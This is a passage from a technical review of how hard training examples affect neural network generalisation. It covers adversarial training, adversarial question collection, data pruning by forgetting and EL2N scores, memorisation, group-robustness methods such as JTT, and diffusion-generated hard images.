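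Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict can be unavoidable, using an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time. Another d features are each only weakly related to it, with a mean of ηy, where y is the class, and a variance of 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, so with η = 3/√d the average alone gives over 99% accuracy. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and an adversary that can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The accurate classifier is then almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, which leaves it with 95% accuracy. Any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ on this problem has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, or 19% if its clean accuracy is 99%, and more training data doesn't raise that limit.

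*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this adversary doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support the objection, because after the shift the weak features favour the other class by odds of about e¹⁸ to 1, while the reliable feature favours the original class by only 19 to 1. Anyone who knew exactly how the data were generated would now choose the other class, so the original label is in effect no longer correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods, because the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Small pixel changes do keep the label valid in practice, though Tsipras and colleagues note that much larger ones, such as 32/255 on CIFAR-10,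 could change the true class.

### AdvProp and separate statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, proposed that training on attacked images lowers accuracy on clean ones because the two have different statistics. On ImageNet, training only on attacked images lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, from 81.7% to 78.2%. Training on attacked images first and clean ones afterwards recovered most of the loss. For the larger EfficientNet-B7, it gave 84.8%, 0.3 percentage points more than ordinary training.

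AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together, but normalises them separately. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the batch. If a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 1, which is wrong for both. AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. At each step, it uses the auxiliary layers to make attacked copies of a clean batch, then updates the shared weights on the sum of the losses for the clean images and the copies. After training, it discards the auxiliary layers.

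| Test set | EfficientNet-B7 | With AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), accuracy | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (textures replaced), accuracy | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other damage), error | 59.4 | 52.9 |

The gains were much larger out of distribution than in distribution, where networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues tried several attack strengths for each network and reported the best result on the ImageNet validation images, so some of these small gains may come from choosing the setting on the test data.

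With five attack steps, AdvProp needs about seven forward and backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs, to match the total computation of ordinary training, severely reduced its accuracy, and proposed ways of making the attacked images with less computation.

### When hard images become harder

Pixel attacks also raise the difficulty of some images far more than others. Suppose a simple classifier gives an image a score of m in favour of the correct class. The gradient at the output has size 1 − σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. An attack that lowers the score by 0.8 raises this to 1 − σ(m − 0.8). The gradient rises from 0.007 to 0.015 for an easy image with m = 5, and from 0.27 to 0.45 for a hard one with m = 1.

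Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and conclude that adversarial training fits hard images mainly by memorising them. By "hard" they mean the natural images that the model misclassified most often during training, not the perturbations. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by this measure and trained on different parts of the ranking with PGD.

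| Images used for adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest (78.46%). Adversarial training on the same hard images gave accuracy under attack below the 10% expected from random guessing. The hard images evidently contain features that ordinary training can use but that are unreliable under attack.

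In another test, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% accuracy on attacked versions of them, while one trained without them scored about 0%. Part of that gap comes from the selection, because Lee and colleagues chose these images for being misclassified. The timing is further evidence of memorisation, since accuracy on the hard training images began to rise and accuracy on attacked test images began to fall when the team lowered the learning rate after 100 epochs.

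Leaving out the hardest images improved robustness until about a fifth of the data was gone, but removing more hurt it. Since that threshold changes with the strength of the attack, Lee and colleagues propose keeping the hard images and softening their labels in proportion to their difficulty.

### People who write questions to fool a model

People can also act as the adversary. In adversarial data collection, workers write examples while a model answers them live, and try to make it fail. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether the resulting data train better models. They randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions to fool BERT, questions to fool ELECTRA (another language model), or questions with no model present. All workers saw the same pool of short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for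 each and highlighted the answers. They earned $0.75 per passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

To protect the labels, a separate group of workers checked about a fifth of the questions. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were invalid, Kaushik and colleagues discarded all of that writer's work. People can keep labels valid better than a formula can because they understand the question, but the bonus also rewards trick questions. One worker, despite instructions not to write such questions, asked for a number one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

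Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, and the third was a random sample of the ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for RoBERTa, a third language model, after training on each set.

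| Test questions | Fooled BERT | Written to fool BERT | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Questions from an earlier study, written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
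| DROP (arithmetic and counting) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved accuracy on other adversarial questions, including those from a different study, and usually lowered it elsewhere. It did not fall on DROP, but DROP's creators had also collected their questions adversarially. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets than questions that had fooled BERT, and the gap was more than 10 points on six of them. The effect of adversarial questions on out-of-distribution accuracy therefore depends on whether the new data are hard in the same way as the training data.

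The middle column shows little benefit from requiring that questions fool BERT. The random sample came from the same workers with the same incentive, but it included questions that BERT had answered correctly, and it beat the questions that fooled BERT on every ordinary and outside test in the table. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT is hard-example mining applied to written questions, and it narrowed the data. In the validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 159. Workers probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and people and wrote about other things.

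Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones reduced the harm. With this mixture, RoBERTa scored higher using the random adversarial sample than using ordinary questions on DROP (46.5 against 40.2) and BioASQ (45.7 against 43.1), but still lower on NewsQA (41.6 against 44.2).

All of these questions came from a single round against a fixed model. Other studies repeat the cycle, retraining the model on each round's examples before people attack it again. Kaushik and colleagues describe two such studies. Dinan and colleagues (2019) found that offensive-language detectors trained over successive adversarial rounds were harder for people to fool than detectors trained on ordinary data. Nie and colleagues (2020) ran three rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. More rounds raised accuracy on adversarial examples, and training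 on a mix of adversarial and original data also raised accuracy on the original test.

In 2022, Wallace and colleagues extended this to 20 rounds, again on natural language inference, and also collected ordinary examples for comparison. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on the ordinary ones. A single round concentrates on one model's weaknesses, but over many rounds the weaknesses change and the examples cover more of the task. Wallace and colleagues used only a small set of passages, so the result doesn't show how well the advantage carries over to new kinds of text.

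## 2018 to 2024: which hard examples carry generalisation

Mining hard examples and writing new ones both assume that a model learns more from hard examples than from easy ones. From 2018, several groups tested that assumption with data pruning. They scored every training example, permanently removed part of the dataset and trained a new network on the rest. If test accuracy didn't fall, the network hadn't needed the removed examples. Removing examples from different parts of the ranking also showed whether the hardest ones helped.

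### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, ranked examples by how often a network forgets them. A forgetting event happens when the network classifies a training example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up. An example classified wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong has two forgetting events. The algorithm stores each example's last result and forgetting count, and checks an example only when it appears in a mini-batch. This misses some events, but checking the whole dataset after every step would take far too long.

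An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. In every one of five training runs, 91.7% of the MNIST digits and 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs were unforgettable. The number of times the network forgot each example was stable across runs that differed only in their random seed, with an average correlation of 0.89.

Toneva and colleagues then deleted the least-forgotten examples and retrained from scratch. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, test accuracy was about the same as with all the data, and with 35% removed it fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. By contrast, deleting images at random lowered accuracy quickly. On MNIST, they could delete 80% of the digits with little loss of accuracy. They consider the forgettable examples roughly equivalent to the support vectors in a support vector machine.

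The hardest examples were a partial exception. When the team removed 5,000 images at a time from different points in the ranking, the damage grew with the number of forgetting events over most of the range but shrank at the very end, apparently because some of the most-forgotten images were hurting the network. Wrong labels are a likely reason, since in a separate run with 20% random labels, the mislabelled images were the most forgotten and none of them was unforgettable.

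Producing the ranking requires a training run, so it saves no time when only one network is trained. The ranking stabilised after about 75 of 200 epochs and carried over to other networks. A ResNet18 trains in two hours and a WideResNet in eight. With the ResNet18's ranking used to choose which 30% of the data to remove, the WideResNet did nearly as well as it did on the full dataset.

### Scores from the first few epochs

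Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that is available much earlier in training. They start from a single gradient step. Removing example j, with gradient g_j, from the batch changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times ‖g_j‖. An example with a small gradient therefore can't affect the others much in that step, though one with a large gradient may also have little effect, because gradients can cancel.

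The GraNd score is the average of ‖g_j‖ over networks trained from different random starting weights. EL2N is a simpler version that averages ‖p − y‖, the output gradient norm listed in the first section's table of difficulty scores. Paul and colleagues computed EL2N 10 or 20 epochs into training and averaged it over ten networks, which worked better than using one network.

Training on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores gave slightly better test accuracy than training on everything. On CIFAR-100, dropping the lowest-scoring quarter lowered test accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Scores computed with one kind of network worked equally well for another, so they seem to reflect the dataset more than the network.

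Paul and colleagues showed that half of CIFAR-10 holds nearly all the useful information, but they didn't show that training on that half is faster. They kept the number of training steps the same whatever the size of the dataset, so a network trained on half the images saw each one twice as often. Scoring the images also took 200 epochs, as many as one full training run, because it used ten networks trained for 20 epochs each.

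*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* tested whether the hardest images were the most useful by training on different subsets of CIFAR-10, each containing 40% of the images. Each subset was a window on the images sorted by difficulty score, and the window moved from the easy end to the hard end. Accuracy rose as the window moved, but the best window left out about 500 of the hardest images, or 1% of the dataset. Many of the hardest images are blurred, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. With 10% random labels, the best window left out more of the hardest images. With clean labels and a 50% window, leaving out the hardest images no longer helped.

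Accuracy dropped sharply when Paul and colleagues pruned much more of the training data. They suspect that keeping only the highest-error examples removes whole subgroups that appear in the test data.

The first version of the paper also reported that GraNd scores worked even when computed before training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, reproduced most of the results but not this one, which came from a bug in Flax, a neural network library. The corrected paper reports that these scores perform poorly.

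### Memorisation and the long tail

These experiments show that a network can do without many easy examples, but not what the hard ones contribute. Feldman (2019) offered a theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Many natural datasets have a long tail, in which rare and unusual cases make up a large share of the data. A network can't predict a rare kind of case from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the few examples it has. During training, a useful rare example may look exactly like a mislabelled one, so to benefit from the first, the network must also memorise the second.

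Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 training photographs are each the only one of their kind, and that 200 of these have wrong labels. If each kind makes up about one in 50,000 future photographs, fitting the 800 correct labels raises test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Fitting the 200 wrong labels lowers it by at most 0.4 points, and probably by less, because the network would have done badly on those kinds anyway. RHO-LOSS skips both rare and mislabelled examples, and under Feldman's theory skipping the rare ones lowers accuracy.

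Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

(probability that a network trained with the example classifies it correctly) − (the same probability for a network trained without it)

A typical photograph of a dog scores near 0, because the other dogs are enough to predict its label. A mislabelled or very unusual one scores near 1. The influence of a training example on a test example is calculated the same way, except that both probabilities are for the test example.

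Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so they could score every image with the same set of networks. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100. About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks saw any given image during training, and about 600 did not. If 90% of the 1,400 and 20% of the 600 classify the image correctly, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.7.

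About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images included outliers and mislabelled images, which probably contributed little, so the other memorised images must have contributed more than the 0.8-point gap suggests.

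Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of images with the same label in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Of these, influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |
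| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |

On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images they influenced fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images therefore helped with their close matches and hardly anything else.

This is the strongest evidence that fitting rare hard cases improves accuracy on test data, but some of it reflects how the datasets were built. The pairs with influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. Accuracy on a test image with a near-copy in the training set is weak evidence of how well the network would handle a new photograph. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those were very similar images from different sessions. These results all concern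 in-distribution accuracy.

Memorisation also happened in the layers before the last one. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a fully trained network, 38 CIFAR-100 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

According to the review *SoK* (2023), only some memorised examples significantly affect any test example. A second review, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets and warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle combinations of rare features.

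### Why the best choice depends on how much data there is

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* when pruning training data should work. Test error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, and the power is often small, so going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as much data. If most new examples are redundant, a well-chosen subset might reach the same error with far fewer examples.

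"Beyond neural scaling laws: beating power law scaling via data pruning" (Sorscher et al., 2022) analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. A "teacher" labels each random input with the sign of a weighted sum of its numbers, and a "student" of the same form tries to learn the teacher's weights from the labelled examples. An example's margin is its distance from the teacher's boundary, and examples with small margins are hard. Pruning keeps only a fraction of the examples. With few examples per weight, keeping the hardest was worse than pruning at random, and keeping the easiest was best. With many, keeping the hardest was best.

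A rough calculation shows why easy examples give lower test error when data are scarce. Suppose there are as many examples as input dimensions (P = N), and the student averages the examples after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. Each example contributes a part along the teacher's weights, equal in size to its margin, and a random part that averaging only partly removes. Random examples have an average margin of about 0.8, which leaves the student 51 degrees from the teacher. The test error is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or 29%. Easy examples with a margin of 2 would reduce the error to 15%, and hard ones with a margin of 0.1 would raise it to 47%, barely better than guessing.

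Once the student is close to the teacher, easy examples add little. When the angle between their decision boundaries is 1.8 degrees, the student misclassifies 1% of random examples. These errors lie between the two boundaries, so their margins are small.

The same reasoning gives the power law. Let ε be the error and α the number of examples per weight. Only a share ε of random examples exposes a mistake. If each of these removes a fixed proportion of the remaining error, the error falls at a rate proportional to ε², so ε is proportional to 1/α. If pruning kept the share of useful examples constant, the rate would be proportional to ε, and the error would fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

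Sorscher and colleagues' exact theory gives the same two patterns. The exponential rate lasts only if one prunes more heavily as the dataset grows. If one keeps a fixed fraction of the hardest examples, error drops quickly at first and then returns to the 1/α law.

The exponential law also requires nearly perfect difficulty scores. In practice the scores come from a probe, a model trained briefly on the data, whose boundary differs from the teacher's. If the two boundaries are 10 degrees apart, there is no benefit in pruning a very large dataset below 24% of its original size, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. A probe with no error would already have the boundary that the student is supposed to learn. The dataset size in the law also includes only the examples the student trains on, although the rest must still be collected and scored.

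Experiments with real networks followed the theory fairly closely. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with images scored by EL2N, keeping hard images worked better when the starting dataset was large, and keeping easy ones worked better when it was small. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that earlier pruning studies missed this because they started with large datasets. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law as they pruned larger starting datasets more heavily. On SVHN this advantage stopped when the scores came from a probe trained for 4 epochs, but they did not see the same limit with a probe trained for 40.

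Pretraining made heavy pruning much easier. A vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet performed as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all of it. This fits the theory if the network had already learned from pretraining what it would have learned from the easy examples.

### ImageNet and the limits of scores

Most pruning studies used small datasets, so Sorscher and colleagues tested eight existing scores on ImageNet, including EL2N, forgetting events and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation, and added two of their own. Most beat random pruning, but only a few matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset, and those needed about 80% of the images, compared with half on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because the people who built ImageNet had already filtered out many uninformative images.

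Memorisation was the best of the existing scores, but computing it takes thousands of training runs. One of the new scores needed no labels and did about as well when at least 70% to 80% of the images were kept. It clusters the images by their embeddings from a network trained without labels, and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the nearest cluster centre.

All the scores made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy until the team partly rebalanced them. Training on the pruned datasets for as many steps as on the full dataset often raised accuracy, but would cancel the saving in time. The gain levelled off before that point, so some of the saving remained.

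Findings conflict on whether EL2N correlates with memorisation. Paul and colleagues found no correlation across 1,015 CIFAR-100 images, while Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet. Paul and colleagues' sample may have been unrepresentative, because 1,015 is also the number of high-influence pairs that Feldman and Zhang found on CIFAR-100. If the images came from those pairs, all of them had memorisation scores of at least 0.25, and this restricted range could have hidden a correlation.

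Scores do worst when only a small part of the data is kept, which is where theory predicts the largest gains. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, report an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that random pruning beats most methods when 30% or less of the data is kept. They attribute this to the change in training objective that comes with any uncorrected selection. As the dataset grows, a random subset represents the whole more closely, so the trained model approaches the best one available. A subset chosen by score approaches a different distribution, and the best model for that distribution may remain worse on the original one however much data is added.

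This seems to contradict Sorscher and colleagues, who found that heavy pruning helps most when data are abundant, but their assumptions differ. Their teacher labels every example correctly and their student can match it exactly, so the teacher's weights are the best possible on every subset, however skewed. Real data have wrong and ambiguous labels, and a real model may be unable to fit the true pattern exactly, so the best weights depend on which examples remain after pruning.

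Ayed and Hayou propose correcting the shift by using 90% of the budget for examples chosen by score and 10% for examples chosen at random. The correction worked on simple problems and gave promising results on images, but they don't claim that it reliably beats random pruning.

### Shortcuts and Just Train Twice

Some examples are hard because they contradict a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data without being part of what the label means. Bayat and colleagues found in 2025 that models that memorise such spurious correlations often generalise worse, as reported in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026).

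Two image datasets became standard tests. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well by relying on the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Each combination of label and shortcut feature forms a group.

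Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains directly on the group with the highest loss, but someone has to label the group of every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the mistakes of a first model instead. Their method, JTT, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, T, so that it learns the shortcut but doesn't have time to memorise the exceptions.
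2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network on this set in the ordinary way.

The table compares it with ordinary training, group DRO and CVaR DRO. At each step, CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, much as online hard example mining does.

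| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0 | 75.9 | 82.5 | 64.4 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 4.0 and 7.6 points respectively. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These 49 images made up 19.1% of the roughly 257 in the set. Most of the other errors came from groups that the first network also classified poorly.

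When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The first network's mistakes were useful for finding neglected groups, but the individual hard images had little special value.

Keeping the error set fixed also mattered. Recomputing it with the second network every 10 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%, while doing so every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. Constant changes to its set of high-loss examples may explain CVaR DRO's weaker results. At some points in training on Waterbirds, that set included as few as 20% of the images in the worst group.

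JTT needs no group labels for its training images, but it needs them for a validation set used to choose T, λ and the other settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small group-labelled validation set was enough to avoid this drop. JTT reached 82.2% on CelebA with 993 validation images and 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119, though halving the Waterbirds set lowered the result to 76.0%.

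### Balancing the groups instead

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared JTT with much simpler methods. One samples training examples so that every class appears equally often, which requires only class labels. Another deletes examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each one five times and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy.

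| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Deletion to equal groups | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 80.5 |

Ordinary training changed the most from the earlier results, rising from 47.2 to 79.7 on CelebA and from 72.6 to 85.5 on Waterbirds. JTT lost its advantage on these two datasets and kept a clear lead over ordinary training only on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where it scored 67.8 against 61.3. Class-balanced sampling reached 67.5 there without training a first model. JTT's results on CelebA also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

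Group labels mattered most for choosing hyperparameters. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points for JTT, 15.6 for ordinary training and 10.4 for deleting examples until the groups were equal in size.

Group DRO was far ahead on one dataset, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0 against 69.6 for the best balancing method. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Idrissi and colleagues think Group DRO led because the shortcut, the presence of words such as "never", helps with only a small part of the data, so balancing the groups changes little.

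They recommend first trying deletion, which removes examples to equalise the groups. It took 5 minutes per epoch, against 74 for JTT, and its accuracy held up over long training runs. Giving small groups extra weight worked in their artificial example only if training stopped early, which fits the finding that the effect of example weights fades as a network fits its data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that deletion also lowers the worst group's error for support vector machines when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

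## 2023 to 2026: images generated to be hard for the classifier

Deleting images from the larger groups to balance a dataset discards most of it, and copying the rare images adds nothing new. The remaining option is to generate new images for the rare groups. The adversarial methods of 2014 to 2022 altered feature vectors or made small changes to the pixels of existing images, partly because realistic new photographs were hard to produce. Text-to-image diffusion models made such photographs much easier to produce, and from 2023 researchers began using a classifier's uncertainty to decide which images to generate.

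### How a classifier can steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that researchers have added to photographs, in amounts from a faint trace to enough to hide the picture completely. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each of dozens of steps, until a clean picture remains. The predicted noise also gives the score, the direction of pixel change that increases the image's probability fastest. A text prompt such as "toucan" changes the prediction, which steers the image towards toucans.

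Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, added a signal from a classifier that they had already trained on real images. At every step the image moves along

∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(y | x) + ω ∇ C(x)

Here x is the image, y the class in the prompt, p the diffusion model's probability and C a measure of how hard the image is for the classifier. The first term keeps the image realistic, the second keeps it in its class and the third makes it harder. The user sets the strengths γ and ω.

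A classifier trained on photographs can't reliably classify a half-noisy image, so Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compute C on an estimate of the finished picture. At each step, subtracting the diffusion model's predicted noise and rescaling gives a blurry version of that picture. Using this estimate takes far less computation than finishing the picture each time.

They tried three versions of C: the classifier's loss, the entropy of its prediction, and a "hardness score" for how far the image's features lie from the average of its class. Loss and entropy behave differently once an image crosses the decision boundary. Suppose an image is generated as a cat and the classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. At a cat probability of 0.5, loss and entropy are both 0.69. At 0.05, the loss has risen to 3.0 but the entropy has fallen to 0.20. Guidance by loss therefore keeps pushing the image further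 after the classifier predicts a dog, while guidance by entropy pushes it back towards the boundary. Entropy is probably the safer choice for keeping the label correct.

Prompts alone often produced the wrong kind of image. "Sorrel" produced the plant, but the ImageNet class is a horse of that colour. "Carpenter's plane" produced wooden aeroplanes, and toucans mostly came out as drawings. The team also conditioned the model on a random real image from the class, and randomly blanked parts of that image's embedding to vary the results.

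They tested mainly on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, 5 to 1,280 per class, and a balanced test set. They generated enough images to bring every class up to 1,300 and trained a new classifier on the real and generated images together. The table gives accuracy on validation images. Rare classes have fewer than 20 real images, and a lower FID means the generated images are closer overall to real ones.

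| Generated images | FID | Accuracy | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 18.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 |
| Text and real image, with blanking | 13.6 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Same, guided by loss | 18.5 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| Same, guided by hardness score | 10.8 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| Same, guided by entropy | 21.4 | 65.7 | 57.7 |

The second row is the most relevant control because it differs from the last row only in the guidance. Entropy guidance added 5.5 points overall and 2.9 on rare classes, but it also produced the least realistic images. The hardness score produced the most realistic images and the lowest accuracy, so realism was a poor predictor of usefulness here.

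Training with entropy-guided images gave 64.7% accuracy on the test images, against 57.9% with images generated from text prompts alone. A published classifier that used the same loss function and no generated images scored 51.0%, so about half of the total gain came from having more images. Making each training batch half real and half generated images raised accuracy by nearly 4 points.

NICO++ is used to test worst-group accuracy. It has 60 classes of animals and objects in six contexts, such as "grass" and "dim", and some combinations of class and context have no training images. Adding 229,000 images made from text prompts raised average accuracy from 85.3% to 86.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 32.7%. With entropy guidance, average accuracy was 85.3% and worst-group accuracy was 49.2%. The text-prompt images are a weaker control than the one on ImageNet-LT because the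 guided images also used real photographs as a starting point, so the guidance may not account for the whole difference.

The procedure doesn't check that a finished image matches its label. The only safeguard is what the diffusion model has learned about the class, and Askari-Hemmat and colleagues show images of an African chameleon that become stranger as ω rises and may eventually no longer show a chameleon. Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, monitored the classifier's probability for the intended class as they raised the guidance strength, and kept that probability below its value for unguided images but well above zero. This catches the worst drift, but a low probability can still mean either a difficult chameleon or an image of something else.

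### Deliberate Practice

The 2023 method used feedback from a finished classifier once. In a follow-up, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, put the generator inside the training loop and trained on no real images at all. The name comes from research on human expertise, in which people improve by working on what they can't yet do. The method, Deliberate Practice, works as follows:

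1. Generate a first set of images from the class names, without guidance, and start training a classifier on them.
2. Measure accuracy on real validation images at regular intervals.
3. When accuracy has failed to improve for a set number of checks, generate a new batch with entropy guidance from the classifier as it now stands.
4. Add the batch to the training set, keep the old images and continue training at the same learning rate.
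5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then stop adding images and lower the learning rate to finish.

The waiting time in step 3 has to grow with the dataset. With a fixed limit of seven checks, the network trained on each of the first 130,000 images about seven times before the next batch arrived. Once there were 1.3 million images, it trained on each one 0.7 times on average, so new batches arrived before it had used the old ones.

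The baseline for Deliberate Practice was a "static" approach that generates the whole dataset without guidance before training starts. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, every run lasted 50,000 steps. The static approach reached 59.4% with 130,000 images and only 62.3% with 4 million, while Deliberate Practice reached 62.7% with 128,000 and 68.9% with 3.1 million. On the full ImageNet, with 100,000 steps per run, Deliberate Practice scored 47.9% with 640,000 images and the static approach scored 45.6% with 13 million.

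An ablation tested whether the gain came from adding images in stages or from guiding their generation. With the same final number of images, ImageNet-100 accuracy was 61.6% when the loop added unguided images and 68.0% when it added guided ones. Adding unguided images in stages gave nearly the same results as generating them all at the start, so the 6.4-point gain came from the guidance. The gain was sensitive to the guidance strength ω, with accuracy falling to 66.7% at ω = 0.03 and 66.9% at ω = 0.07. Making the newest images twice as likely to appear in a batch did not help.

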